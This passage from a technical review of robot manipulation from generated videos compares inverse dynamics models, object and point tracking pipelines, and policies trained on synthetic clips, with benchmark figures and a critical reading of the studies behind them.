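The generated frames don't have to be accurate in every pixel. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to them before passing them to the IDM. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 reduced success by at most 7.0 points, but 0.3 caused a sharp drop. A slight blur reduced success by 9.2 points. These changes degrade the picture but leave the objects and the gripper in the right places.

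Incorrect motion in the generated video is a different problem, because the IDM may decode it accurately. In one LIBERO task, IRIS's generator shows a bowl rising before the robot's fingers have closed around it. The IDM outputs actions that match these frames, and the robot succeeds in 31% of trials, compared with an average of 97.4% on the other nine tasks in that set.

### Perfect frames and unfamiliar layouts

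When a robot fails, it is hard to tell whether the generator produced a bad plan or the inverse dynamics model (IDM) decoded the wrong actions from a good one. Zhang and colleagues tested the IDM alone by giving it real future frames from successful demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues used LIBERO-Long, which has ten tasks and 50 demonstrations of each, every one with a different starting layout. They trained the IDM on 30 demonstrations per task, without the wrist camera, then tested it from all 50 layouts with a perfect video of the solution. It succeeded in 76.7% of trials from the 30 familiar layouts and 19.5% from the 20 held-out ones.

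Training the IDM first on recordings of the simulated robot making random movements, and then on the same demonstrations, raised the success rate from held-out layouts to 56.5%. The random recordings contained no instructions or examples of finished tasks, so they could help only by showing the IDM a wider range of commands and their effects.

The real frames followed a fixed timetable, so if the arm fell behind or knocked an object, the next frame no longer matched the scene in front of the robot. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with generated frames, making new ones from the current camera image as the task went on. The table gives both sets of results. The familiar-layout figures for generated frames are calculated from the gaps reported in the paper.

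| Future frames | IDM training | Familiar layouts | Held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, fixed timetable | Demonstrations only | 76.7% | 19.5% |
| Real, fixed timetable | Random motion, then demonstrations | 87.7% | 56.5% |
| Generated, updated during the task | Demonstrations only | 67.3% | 38.0% |
| Generated, updated during the task | Random motion, then demonstrations | 86.3% | 73.0% |

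On held-out layouts, the robot did better with generated frames than with real ones, but it also got a new plan whenever the old one ran out, so this result doesn't show that the generated frames were better pictures. For the IDM trained only on demonstrations, switching to generated frames with replanning cut the gap between familiar and held-out layouts from 57.2 points to 29.3. A large part of the original gap may therefore have come from the fixed timetable. The remaining 29.3 points are better evidence of a weakness in the IDM, and pretraining on random motion reduced them to 13.3.

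Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on all 50 videos of each task, including the 20 they withheld from the IDM. The held-out layouts were therefore new only to the IDM, so the 73.0% doesn't show how well the whole system would do in a layout absent from the training data of both models.

Random motion helps most when demonstrations are scarce. Averaged over LIBERO, it added 64.7 points when the IDM had one demonstration per task, but only 2.7 points when it had all 50. It still takes a lot of recording, with 1.92 million random steps in simulation compared with 339,000 steps of demonstrations. On the real robot, where Zhang and colleagues used far less random motion, leaving it out reduced average success from 75.3% to 62.0%. A robot that moves at random can also break things, so a simulator or a bare tabletop is a better place to collect this data than a kitchen with breakable dishes.

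### Keeping the IDM fixed and changing the frames

In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the complementary test. They trained one IDM broadly, froze it, and compared its decoding of recorded and generated frames.

Their IDM, called AoE, learned from 9,637 hours of data, mostly from real and simulated robots. For each arm, it predicts where the gripper starts and ends in the image, how much its distance from the camera changes, how it rotates, and whether it opens or closes. Geometry then converts the predicted end point into a position in the robot's own coordinates. If the end point is at pixel $(u, v)$ and depth $z$, its position is

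$$p = R^{\top}\!\left(z\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\ v\\ 1\end{bmatrix} - t\right)$$

The matrix $K$ describes the camera's lens and pixel grid, while $R$ and $t$ convert between the robot's coordinates and the camera's. All three come from camera calibration, so the network doesn't have to learn a new coordinate system for every robot. A variant that directly predicted 3D positions fitted its training data well but succeeded in 0.0% of trials on unseen tasks, compared with 29.2% for AoE in the same test.

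Zhao, Ye and colleagues then trained two video generators, Cosmos and Wan 2.2, on LIBERO-90, a larger set of tasks from the same benchmark, after removing the test tasks. For RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, they trained the generators on 25 tasks and tested on 25 others. The "easy" and "hard" columns refer to clean and randomised scenes.

| Source of actions | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
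|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions, replayed | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| AoE on recorded frames | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| AoE on Cosmos frames | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| AoE on Wan 2.2 frames | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Replaying the logged actions gives a realistic upper limit on the success rate, well below 100%. On LIBERO, AoE scores about 15 points below that limit when it infers the actions from recorded frames, and it almost always fails when it infers them from generated frames.

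More attempts helped only a little. With 50 videos for each starting state, at least one succeeded in 5.9% of states for Cosmos and 4.6% for Wan 2.2. The reported success rate for single Cosmos attempts in this part of the study was 0.35%. If every attempt had that same independent chance, at least one of 50 would succeed in about 16% of states. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in a few easier states. Repeated attempts also required a simulator that could reset the scene after each failure, which isn't possible in a real kitchen.

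A smaller test rules out several other explanations. Zhao, Ye and colleagues selected 300 cases in which the logged actions worked and the gripper was visible. AoE succeeded in 93.7% of them from recorded frames but only 2.0% from fully generated frames. Compression caused little of this drop, since success was still 91.3% when they passed the recorded frames through the generator's compression network and back. A separate geometric method used in place of AoE also fell from 92.0% on recorded frames to 3.0% on generated ones.

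Other IDMs also failed on the generated frames. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, VERA's IDM succeeded in 55.5% of trials from recorded frames and 1.8% from frames generated by Wan 2.2. The IDM from DreamGen, a system that uses generated videos to train policies, succeeded in 54.8% and 0.9%, respectively. Both had an advantage over AoE because their training included data from the benchmark, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to AoE.

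When Zhao, Ye and colleagues added sensor noise to recorded LIBERO-Plus frames, AoE's success rate fell to 0.0%, although replaying the logged actions still succeeded 83.8% of the time. It is also unclear whether AoE had seen the LIBERO simulator during training. The published list of training data contains no LIBERO footage, but an appendix describes selecting LIBERO tasks for pretraining. Both accounts exclude the test tasks.

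### Small errors where the gripper meets the object

In a blinded study of 200 Cosmos clips, a majority of raters judged 77.0% to be physically plausible and 67.5% to show the task completed, but the robot succeeded with only 0.5% of them. UniPi's last-frame classifier measured roughly what the raters did when they judged task completion, so its 77.1% is weak evidence of what a robot could do with the clips it scored.

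Small errors in a video can be enough to cause failure. Zhao, Ye and colleagues shifted the contact area between the gripper and the object by four pixels in short recorded segments. Success fell from 75.5% to 23.0%, although raters still considered 86.0% of the edited videos plausible. When they made an edit of the same size in the background, success was 72.5%.

They also repaired generated segments by pasting in parts of the real frames. Success rose from 1.5% with no repair to 3.0% with the background repaired, 18.5% with the gripper repaired, and 32.0% with the area of contact between gripper and object repaired. Much of the fault therefore lies in the gripper and the contact area, but not all of it, since most repaired segments still failed. The results also suggest a training target, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues get much better results by penalising generators for errors in the actions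 that AoE recovers.

An IDM can also check whether a model that generates a video and its actions together has made the two match. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *EVO-WAM* that such a model can generate a video of a successful attempt while outputting actions that wouldn't produce it. They use a vision-language model to check that the task looks complete, then an IDM to infer the actions from the video. If the mean squared difference between the inferred actions and the model's own exceeds a fixed threshold, they discard the example. After four rounds of training on the examples that passed both checks, one model's average success on seven new simulated tasks rose from 26.9% to 68.0%. This is an easier use of an IDM than driving the robot with it, because misreading a clip often only means discarding an example.

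### Why the two tests blame different parts

IRIS's results suggest that the IDM limits performance, while AoE's suggest that the generator does. These results are compatible because each study gave the other component favourable conditions. In IRIS, Zhang and colleagues tested a narrowly trained IDM with a generator that had learned from videos of the same tasks and layouts. In AoE, Zhao, Ye and colleagues tested generators on tasks absent from the generators' training data, with an IDM trained on thousands of hours of data.

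In an experiment from the AoE study that brings the two closer together, Zhao, Ye and colleagues gave their generators demonstrations of the test tasks and measured how quickly the frames became usable. The values in the first row are slightly higher than in the main test because the starting checkpoint is different.

| Demonstrations per test task | Cosmos | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
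| 5 | 18.2% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 25.2% |
| 25 | 43.4% | 38.6% |
| 50 | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 53.0% |

Recorded frames gave 57.2% on the same trials, so generated frames were nearly as useful as recorded ones with 50 demonstrations per task, the number of videos IRIS's generator had. Zhang and colleagues found the IDM to be the bottleneck under this condition.

Training a generator on a task isn't enough if the scene changes. In the LIBERO-Plus experiments, the generators had trained on the original LIBERO tasks, but in scenes with altered layouts, Cosmos frames led to success in 0.1% of trials and Wan 2.2 frames in 0.5%, compared with 53.6% for recorded frames. IRIS's good results on held-out layouts may therefore depend heavily on its generator having trained on videos of those layouts. The comparison doesn't show how heavily, because LIBERO-Plus may change the scenes more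 than IRIS's held-out demonstrations did.

Neither study withholds the same layouts or tasks from both the generator and a narrowly trained IDM, and then broadens the training of each separately. Such an experiment would show how generator and IDM errors combine. For now, the most reasonable reading is that a robot needs both an IDM with broad experience of the robot's own movements and a generator that can place the gripper accurately in the scene at hand. Random motion can provide the IDM's experience fairly easily, but accurate gripper placement still seems to require demonstrations of the task, or at least videos of it, which removes much of the appeal of generating a demonstration.

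That conclusion applies to systems that decode a robot's motion from pictures of the robot. RIGVid follows only the object and has no IDM to train, so IRIS's problem with narrow training data doesn't arise in the same form. Many of the defects found in the AoE study, such as flat grippers and impossible finger positions, are in a part of the picture that RIGVid doesn't use.

A low score with an IDM is a poor basis for ruling out a video generator, because success can depend heavily on the decoder. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* reports 9.88% success when an IDM decoded Kling's clips, whereas RIGVid, which tracks objects instead, averaged 52.5% with unfiltered clips from Kling v1.6. The tasks, prompts and possibly the versions of Kling differ, so the 43-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of tracking objects.

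Object tracking can still suffer from some of the same errors. If the watering can in the generated video stops a few centimetres short of the plant, a robot that follows its path exactly will pour water on the table. A tracker also has to use a flat image to estimate how far away the can is, whereas an IDM can learn to infer depth from recordings of its own robot.

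## Tracking points and objects in the generated video

A system that tracks objects doesn't need to train an IDM. While the gripper holds the watering can firmly, the can's path determines the gripper's, so the system only has to work out the can's 3D motion from the 2D video.

### From pixels to a gripper path

Patel and colleagues first locate the object that should move. Given the photograph and the command, a VLM identifies the watering can, a detector puts a box around it, and a segmentation model turns the box into a *mask*, the set of pixels that belong to the can.

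The next step is to estimate depth, the distance of each visible point in front of the camera. A depth camera measured it for the photograph, but the later frames are generated, so a network has to estimate their depth from the images alone. These estimates have an unknown scale and shift, so the network may rank points correctly from near to far but get every distance wrong by the same factor and offset.

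Because the clip starts from the photograph, its first frame has both an estimated and a measured depth. Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream2Flow*, choose the scale $s$ and shift $b$ that bring the two into line, then apply the same correction to the estimated depth $\tilde{Z}_t$ of every frame $t$:

$$Z_t = s\,\tilde{Z}_t + b$$

With a corrected depth, the system can place a pixel in space. In the *pinhole model*, all light enters the camera through a single point, and a pixel at $(u, v)$ with depth $z$ shows the point $(X, Y, z)$, where

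$$X = \frac{(u-c_x)\,z}{f_x}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v-c_y)\,z}{f_y}$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels, and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image. The matrix $K$ in AoE's formula holds these four numbers. The camera's known position then converts the point into the robot's coordinates.

A point tracker follows the can by finding pixels from inside the mask in every later frame and marking the frames where each one is hidden. Lifting the visible points into 3D gives *object flow*, the paths of many points on the object.

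For a solid object, six numbers per frame are enough: three for position and three for orientation. Together they make up its *6D pose*. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NovaFlow*, find the change in pose by least squares. Let $f_i^1$ be the position of point $i$ in the first frame and $f_i^t$ its position in frame $t$, with $c^1$ and $c^t$ the averages over all $N$ points. The rotation $R^t$ and translation $d^t$ are

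$$R^t = \arg\min_{R \in SO(3)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| R\,(f_i^1 - c^1) - (f_i^t - c^t) \big\|^2, \qquad d^t = c^t - R^t c^1$$

where $SO(3)$ is the set of all rotations in space. Subtracting the averages removes the translation, and a standard matrix factorisation then gives the best rotation directly, with no search. Three points that don't lie on a line are enough in principle, and extra points average out tracking errors. In CASTER, Dai and colleagues still use this combination of per-frame depth, dense 3D points and a rigid fit.

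The robot then has to pick up the real can. In RIGVid, a separate network proposes grasps from the depth camera's view, and the arm uses the highest-scoring one near the mask. Let $O_0$ and $G_0$ be the poses of the object and the gripper at that moment, written as 4 by 4 matrices. Retargeting takes two multiplications:

$$X = O_0^{-1} G_0, \qquad G_t = O_t X$$

The matrix $X$ describes where the gripper is relative to the object. It stays constant as long as the object doesn't slip, so every object pose $O_t$ in the clip gives a gripper pose $G_t$, from which standard robot software computes the joint angles. A different robot needs only a different $X$. When Patel and colleagues moved the pouring task from their usual arm to ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the success rate fell from 100% to 80%. They attribute most of the drop to camera calibration problems.

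A stable grasp can still be wrong for the task. To open a toaster oven, for instance, the gripper has to hold the door. Dharmarajan and colleagues locate the generated hand's thumb in the clip and choose a proposed grasp within 2 cm of it. If there is none, they choose the proposed grasp nearest to the part that moves.

### What a depth error does to the path

Suppose the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and the can is 0.8 m away. If the can moves 60 pixels to the right in the image, it has moved $0.8 \times 60/600 = 0.08$ m, or 8 cm. If the depth estimate is 10% too large, the computed movement is 8.8 cm, only 8 mm too long. But the can's estimated position is also 8 cm too far from the camera, which could put the spout behind the plant.

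An error that stays the same throughout the clip does less harm, because the robot copies the can's movement from wherever it grasps the can. If the can slides sideways without turning, an extra 8 cm of depth in every frame leaves the path almost unchanged. If the can also turns, the error may not cancel, because the computed rotation can be about the wrong point. *PointPilot* (2026) describes how errors in estimated depth also affect real robot recordings. They misplace objects relative to the gripper, even with a correct mask, and so distort the transform between the two.

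Errors that change during the clip are worse. Patel and colleagues found two kinds in RIGVid's clips. In one clip, the watering can hardly moved, yet its estimated depth fell from 40.1 cm to 38.2 cm in 0.066 seconds. In another, a spatula came visibly close to the camera, but its estimated depth changed by only 6.8 cm. Real videos produced similar errors, so they probably come more from the depth network than from the generator. RIGVid smooths the recovered path with a moving average, which reduces flicker but can't restore movement that is missing from the estimates.

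A correction computed on the first frame can't remove errors that arise later. In *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), aligning estimated depth with the first frame made the depth more consistent but left noticeable errors. Adding the depth estimates didn't help recover hand poses, so the final system leaves them out.

Researchers also differ on how to make the correction. RIGVid fits a scale and a shift to the area around the object. Li and colleagues multiply by a single factor, the ratio of the median measured depth to the median estimated depth, and report that this is more stable. This is probably because the visible side of one object covers only a few centimetres of depth, so many combinations of scale and shift fit about equally well. If the fitted scale is 20% too low and the shift compensates at 80 cm, an object that comes 20 cm closer will seem to come only 16 cm closer. *NovaPlan* (2026) fits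 both scale and shift but excludes outlying pixels. *Dex4D* (2026) reports smoother 3D tracks from calibrating relative depth than from networks that estimate distances in metres.

Exact depth raised success on recorded footage in both RIGVid and *Dream.exe*. Zhao and colleagues warn that even small depth errors near the gripper can cause large errors in its 3D path, so they use a depth network adapted to robots.

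Some systems avoid estimating depth for the generated frames. They take the 3D positions $x_i$ of the points from the real photograph, follow the points in 2D, and search for the rigid motion that would make them appear at the tracked pixels $q_i^t$:

$$\min_{R,\,d}\ \sum_i \big\| q_i^t - \Pi(R x_i + d) \big\|^2$$

The function $\Pi$ projects a 3D point into the image. *Learning to Act from Actionless Videos through Dense Correspondences* (Ko, Mao and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in AVDC. *GenVid2Robot* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to discard points that don't fit the common motion.

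Distance then comes from perspective, since a closer object looks larger, but the effect is small. With the same camera, an object 10 cm wide covers 75 pixels at 80 cm and about 83 pixels at 72 cm. An error of one pixel in its apparent width therefore shifts its computed distance by about a centimetre. If the generator wrongly enlarges an object even slightly, the object will seem to move towards the camera.

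### Optical flow and point tracks

*Optical flow* is an estimate of where every pixel in one frame has moved to in the next. AVDC chains these estimates to follow an object through eight generated frames. The method needs no action labels, and because it takes depth only from the first frame, Ko and colleagues could train their generator on ordinary colour video. But an error in one step carries over into all later steps, as it does when an IDM predicts displacements in open loop. Optical flow between neighbouring frames also cannot recover a point after a hand has passed in front of it.

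AVDC limits the damage by replanning. If the robot moves less than 1 mm over 15 consecutive steps without finishing the task, the system generates a new video from the current camera image. This helps a robot that is stuck, but not one that is moving steadily in the wrong direction.

AVDC also depends on usable depth and an accurate mask. *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (2025) replaces the geometry with a small network trained to convert optical flow into actions. Training the network requires only a small set of videos with logged actions, but those videos are still robot data, which tracking was meant to avoid collecting.

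Point trackers such as CoTracker3 follow selected points over many frames and can often find a hidden point again when it reappears. Rotation is harder for them because it can hide points for much longer. If a spatula turns over, the points selected on its upper side may stay out of view for the rest of the clip. Patel and colleagues found that two different point trackers lost too many points during large rotations to give a stable pose, so a stronger tracker may not solve the problem.

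The generated hand can hide points too, especially on a small object. Li and colleagues therefore prompt for a hand that doesn't cover the object.

A point near the edge of an object can also slip onto the background. Even a slip of one pixel matters, because the system then lifts the point into 3D using the depth of whatever lies behind the object. Dharmarajan and colleagues found that such slips could make the robot push an oven door towards its hinge. They now discard any point that leaves the mask of the moving part.

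In GenVid2Robot, Huang and colleagues use a VLM to suggest parts of the object, such as the handle, spout and lid, and place up to five points on each. The tracker kept 91.8% of these points, compared with 72.4% of points placed at random.

GenVid2Robot also uses the tracks to reject bad clips. If no single rigid motion fits the points' paths, the object has probably bent or melted, or the tracker has lost the points. A clip is rejected when the mismatch averages at least 5 pixels or reaches 12 pixels in the worst frame. Without this check, the average success rate over four real tasks fell from 86% to 71%. The check doesn't measure whether the motion suits the task, so it would accept a clip in which a watering can keeps its shape but stops short of the plant.

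*Track2Act* (2024) uses a network to predict tracks directly from an image of the scene and a goal image. This removes the need for a full video, but the paths the points take between the two images then depend entirely on what the network has learned.

### Objects that bend or have moving parts

A scarf has no single pose, so a rigid fit to its points gives a meaningless average. Object flow doesn't require a rigid shape, because it records each point's path separately. The system then looks for commands that bring the real points close to the generated ones. If $\hat{x}_t[i]$ is the predicted position of point $i$ and $P_t[i]$ its position in the generated flow, Dharmarajan and colleagues minimise

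$$\sum_t \Big( \sum_i \big\| \hat{x}_t[i] - P_t[i] \big\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{control}} \Big)$$

where $\lambda_{\text{control}}$ penalises jerky movements and positions the arm can't reach. This also helps with rigid objects. When most of the points are out of view, the first term has little influence, and the penalty on jerky movement carries the arm smoothly to the next frame with good tracks. A separate rigid fit for each frame would produce a noisy pose from the few points left.

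The difficulty is predicting how the points will respond to a command. For real objects, Dream2Flow assumes that the part in the gripper moves rigidly and that everything else stays still. This assumption suits an oven door much better than a scarf. In NovaFlow, Li and colleagues plan how to straighten a rope using a learned model that represents it as many particles. They repeatedly choose a sequence of actions, execute the first one and plan again. The rope model needs three cameras, while the rigid tasks need only one.

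A particle-based dynamics model can help even with a solid object. In a simulated task, Dharmarajan and colleagues had a robot push a T-shaped block across a board to a target position. The robot succeeded in 52 of 100 trials when its dynamics model predicted the motion of individual points, but in only 12 when the model predicted the block's pose. Both versions used the same generated flow to show where the block should go, so the difference came from predicting what a push would do.

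### Tracking a known shape

Another way to handle rotation is to give the tracker a complete 3D model of the object in advance. When one side turns away, the tracker can match the model to the side that comes into view.

*Dreamitate* (2024) tracks a tool whose CAD model is known. Its generator produces video of the scene from two viewpoints, and a pose tracker combines them to locate the tool in each frame. The robot has the same tool mounted on its arm, so it can use the tracked poses directly as actions, without choosing a grasp. But the method works only for tasks that the tool can do. Dreamitate is also the earlier system that needed 1,822 demonstrations, by Patel and colleagues' count.

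RIGVid tracks the object itself, using a tracker called FoundationPose, which needs a 3D mesh of every object the robot will handle. To make a mesh, someone holds the object in front of a depth camera and turns it to show all sides. This is much less work than demonstrating a task, but RIGVid can't handle a new object until someone has scanned it.

Patel and colleagues also tried a version that builds the mesh while tracking. It succeeded in nine of ten pouring trials, close to the usual result, but took about 30 minutes to process each clip.

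Leaving out estimated depth made the poses less stable. Patel and colleagues compared FoundationPose with MegaPose, which they ran on the colour frames alone, and measured how far each recovered path strayed from a smoothed version of itself. Over ten pouring clips, the typical deviation in orientation was 14.3 degrees for FoundationPose and 37.5 degrees for MegaPose. If a spout is 30 cm from the gripper, even a 14-degree turn of the gripper moves the spout by about 7 cm, so RIGVid has to smooth the path before the arm can follow it.

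### Comparing the trackers

Patel and colleagues compared five ways of recovering motion from the same generated videos, using their usual four tasks and ten videos per task. The layout was the same in every trial of a task, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

| Method | What it follows | What it needs besides the clip | Main problem | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGVid | 6D object pose | Object mesh, first-frame depth | Wrong depth estimates | 85.0% |
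| Gen2Act, tracks only | Sparse points | First-frame depth | Too few points after rotation or occlusion | 67.5% |
| 4D-DPM | Learned 3D features | Video of the object from all sides | Jerky, unstable tracking | 35.0% |
| AVDC | Optical flow | First-frame depth | Accumulated errors | 32.5% |
| Track2Act | Points predicted from two images | First-frame depth | Tracks that leave the true path | 7.5% |

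Patel and colleagues adapted all four alternatives, and some differ greatly from the original systems. Gen2Act normally trains a policy on robot data, but here it contributes only its point tracks. Track2Act used the last frame of each clip as its goal image and ran without its learned correction policy, and AVDC ran without replanning. The scores therefore compare ways of extracting a path, not the complete systems.

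With 40 trials per method, RIGVid's lead over AVDC, 4D-DPM and Track2Act is far too large to be chance. Its lead over Gen2Act's tracks is less certain. RIGVid succeeded 34 times and Gen2Act's tracks 27, a gap of just under two standard errors if the trials are treated as independent. RIGVid also had a mesh, which the point tracks did not, so part of the gap may come from the extra information rather than a better representation of motion. All four tasks involve a solid object, the case that best suits a 6D pose.

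Dharmarajan and colleagues made a different comparison, using a real robot and clips from Veo 3. The tasks were putting bread in a bowl, opening a toaster oven and covering a bowl with a scarf.

| Method | Successes with the bread, out of 10 | With the oven | With the scarf | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid fit to optical flow | 7 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Rigid fit to point tracks | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
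| Dream2Flow | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 |

Dream2Flow calls the middle method RIGVid, but this version has neither a mesh nor a 6D pose tracker, so the results don't show that Dream2Flow beats the original RIGVid. They suggest that optimising the whole path is better than fitting a separate pose to each frame, although 19 successes against 13 in 30 trials is weak evidence. Object flow can represent a scarf, but the robot still failed to cover the bowl in seven of ten trials.

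Li and colleagues tested NovaFlow on a mug, a block, a cup, a plant, a drawer and a rope. They report that it succeeded more often than both the other methods that needed no demonstrations, including AVDC, and imitation policies trained on 10 or 30 demonstrations per task. An IDM trained on 30 demonstrations did poorly because the generated clips looked too different from its training footage, which is consistent with the problems IDMs had in the AoE experiments.

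NovaFlow's most demanding task was putting a block into a hole, which requires millimetre precision. The system generated eight clips, drew the recovered object flow from each one on the starting image, and had a VLM pick the best. With the open generator Wan 2.1, 15% of the clips contained usable flow and the robot succeeded in 40% of trials. Giving Wan a goal image raised these figures to 46% and 80%. Veo reached 75% and 80% without a goal image. If clips fail independently, eight clips with a 46% pass rate almost always include a usable one, so the remaining failures probably come from choosing the wrong clip or executing it badly.

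Huang and colleagues likewise report that GenVid2Robot did better than their own versions of RIGVid and NovaFlow. In each of these comparisons, the researchers found that their own method was best, and they had adapted the competing methods themselves, so the leading methods can't be ranked reliably yet. There is better evidence for the weakness of chained optical flow, since AVDC did badly in two separate studies on tasks with a lot of rotation. RIGVid's pose tracker has the strongest evidence for solid objects that somebody can scan beforehand, while 3D flow is more practical for doors, ropes and objects without a mesh.

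### Why the remaining trials fail

The main cause of failure differs from system to system. In RIGVid, it was errors in estimated depth. Dharmarajan and colleagues examined 60 real trials of Dream2Flow and attributed 12 failures to the generated video, four to flow extraction and four to the robot's execution. In half of the 12 video failures, an object changed shape or a new one appeared; for example, a piece of bread turned into a stack of crackers. In NovaFlow, most failures occurred while grasping or executing the motion. GenVid2Robot succeeded in 69 of 80 trials, and eight of its 11 failures came from the limits of the arm's workspace.

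Filtering probably explains some of these differences. RIGVid, NovaFlow and GenVid2Robot reject or choose between clips before the arm moves, so fewer bad videos reach the robot and later steps account for a larger share of the failures. Dream2Flow tracks the clip without filtering first.

A better generator can therefore improve tracking without any change to the tracker. Dream2Flow opened the oven in eight of ten trials with Veo 3, four with Kling 2.1 and two with Wan 2.1. Wan often moved the camera, although the tracker assumes a still camera. Both Wan and Kling sometimes turned the door around the wrong axis.

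### Correcting the motion during execution

RIGVid keeps tracking the real object while the arm moves. If the object is more than 3 cm or 20 degrees away from its planned pose, the robot returns to the last point it reached successfully and continues from there. Patel and colleagues show it recovering after a person pushes the arm and after a bad grasp lets the object rotate. The recovery is closed-loop, but the planned path still comes from the original clip, so if somebody moves the plant it is watering, the robot will pour water where the plant used to be.

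GenVid2Robot makes a smaller correction by comparing the expected depth with the depth camera's reading and shifting the gripper by at most 5 to 10 mm along the viewing direction. If the object or target moves much farther, the system has to start again with a new photograph.

Starting again with a new video takes minutes. Dream2Flow needs between 3 and 11 minutes to produce its object flow, mostly for video generation. NovaFlow takes about two minutes with Veo, including 100 seconds for depth estimation, and about 12 minutes with Wan. A faster video generator alone would not make these systems fast enough to replan during a pour.

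A policy trained to follow the flow can react without a new video. Dharmarajan and colleagues trained policies to open a simulated door, using a reward that increased as the door progressed through the generated motion. Over 100 door positions, a fixed arm and a four-legged robot with an arm both succeeded every time, and a humanoid succeeded 94 times. With a hand-written reward, the three robots succeeded 99, 99 and 96 times. The training was easier than it would be on a real door, because the system calculated the positions of points on the door from the door's simulated angle instead of tracking them with a camera.

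## Training a policy to imitate the generated video

Dream2Flow's door-opening policies used the generated motion only during training. A policy can also take a generated video as an input, or learn from a large set of generated videos as if they were recorded demonstrations.

| Role of the clip | What the policy receives when it runs | What it learns from | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The clip and current camera images | Robot demonstrations, each paired with a clip | Robot commands |
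| Training data | Camera images, often with an instruction | Generated clips with inferred actions | Robot commands |
| Reference for reinforcement learning | The state of the robot and any object, often with the motion to follow | A reward for staying close to the clip | Commands, usually in a simulator |

### Giving the clip to the policy

In Gen2Act, a frozen generator takes the instruction and a photograph of the scene and produces a video of a person doing the task. The policy receives this video along with the robot's recent camera images, and outputs the next commands. The video stays the same, but the policy runs in closed loop because it keeps receiving new camera images.

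The policy learns by behaviour cloning, so it needs robot demonstrations. For each demonstration, the generator uses the first frame and the instruction to make a video of a human doing the task. The policy then learns to predict the robot's logged actions from this video and the robot's images. Training it to predict how points in the scene move as well encourages it to use the motion in the generated video.

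Gen2Act needs no depth estimates or hand-written retargeting rules because its policy learns from examples how human motion corresponds to gripper motion. However, *Entangle* warns that the policy may not follow the generated video.

### Turning clips into training data

DreamGen fine-tunes a video generator on footage of the target robot, then prompts it with new instructions and starting images. An IDM labels the generated clips with actions, and a policy trains on them by behaviour cloning. This all happens before the robot is deployed, so it doesn't have to wait for a video at run time. Because the policy learns from many clips, no single bad one determines what the robot does. But if the gripper closes a centimetre short of the handle in most of them, the policy will learn to do the same.

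In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured what synthetic robot videos can add to real data. Their system, RoboTryOn, starts from real videos of people instead of text prompts. It replaces the person's arms and hands with the robot's, and an IDM then infers the actions. They tested it on two real two-armed robots, OpenArm and RB-Y1, with 28 trials per task. Four pick-and-place tasks had 50 teleoperated demonstrations each. Seven new tasks, including pouring, brushing and carrying a box with both arms, had only human videos.

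| Training data | Familiar tasks, OpenArm | Familiar tasks, RB-Y1 | New tasks, OpenArm | New tasks, RB-Y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated demonstrations | 47.3% | 69.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Converted human videos | 57.1% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 40.3% |
| Both | 75.9% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 46.9% |

Two earlier methods, which directly retarget the hand motion in human videos, reached at most 8.2% on the new tasks. The middle row still depends on robot data, because the networks that convert and label the videos were trained on teleoperated recordings. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic robot footage with inferred actions can teach new skills when the underlying motion is right. But because the human videos show people really doing the tasks, it doesn't test whether a generator can produce the right motion from a sentence.

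*V-Dreamer* (He, Chen et al., 2026) generates nearly everything from text. A language model lists the objects for a scene, other models create them in 3D, and a physics simulator checks that they rest stably on the table. Wan 2.2 then generates a clip whose first frame is a picture of this scene. V-Dreamer tracks points on the object, lifts them into 3D, chooses a grasp and computes a path for the simulated arm. A workstation with eight graphics cards produces about 600 of these demonstrations an hour.

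In V-Dreamer, He and colleagues trained policies only on synthetic demonstrations and tested them in simulation on picking up unfamiliar mugs and placing them on a target object. The success rate rose from 3.5% with 500 demonstrations to 25.9% with 1,000 and 37.0% with 2,500. They didn't compare these policies with ones trained on real demonstrations, so the results don't show what V-Dreamer adds to real data. The system also has no automatic filter for poor trajectories, which may have lowered the success rates.

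He et al. tested a policy trained on a single synthetic demonstration on a real arm. It succeeded in 50% of trials with extra clutter on the table, 20% with different objects, 15% when they moved the object and its target, and 0% with the camera blocked. They interpret the last result as proof that the policy responds to what the camera shows and doesn't just replay a path. That result does show that the policy needs the image, but the 15% success rate after the move suggests that it had learned little beyond the one path.

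### A reward for staying close to the clip

Reinforcement learning needs no action labels, only a reference motion recovered from the clip. A typical tracking reward is

$$r_t = \exp\!\big(-k\,\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the position of the robot or object at time $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is the reference position, and $k$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. With positions in metres and $k = 100$, an error of 5 cm gives a reward of 0.78, 10 cm gives 0.37 and 20 cm gives 0.02.

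The policy sends commands to simulated motors, and the simulator computes the forces and collisions that determine $x_t$, so the policy can't place the hand directly at $\hat{x}_t$. If the clip shows fingers passing through the handle of the watering can, the simulated fingers stop at the surface. The policy then can't get a perfect score, and the highest score it can get comes from a physically possible motion.

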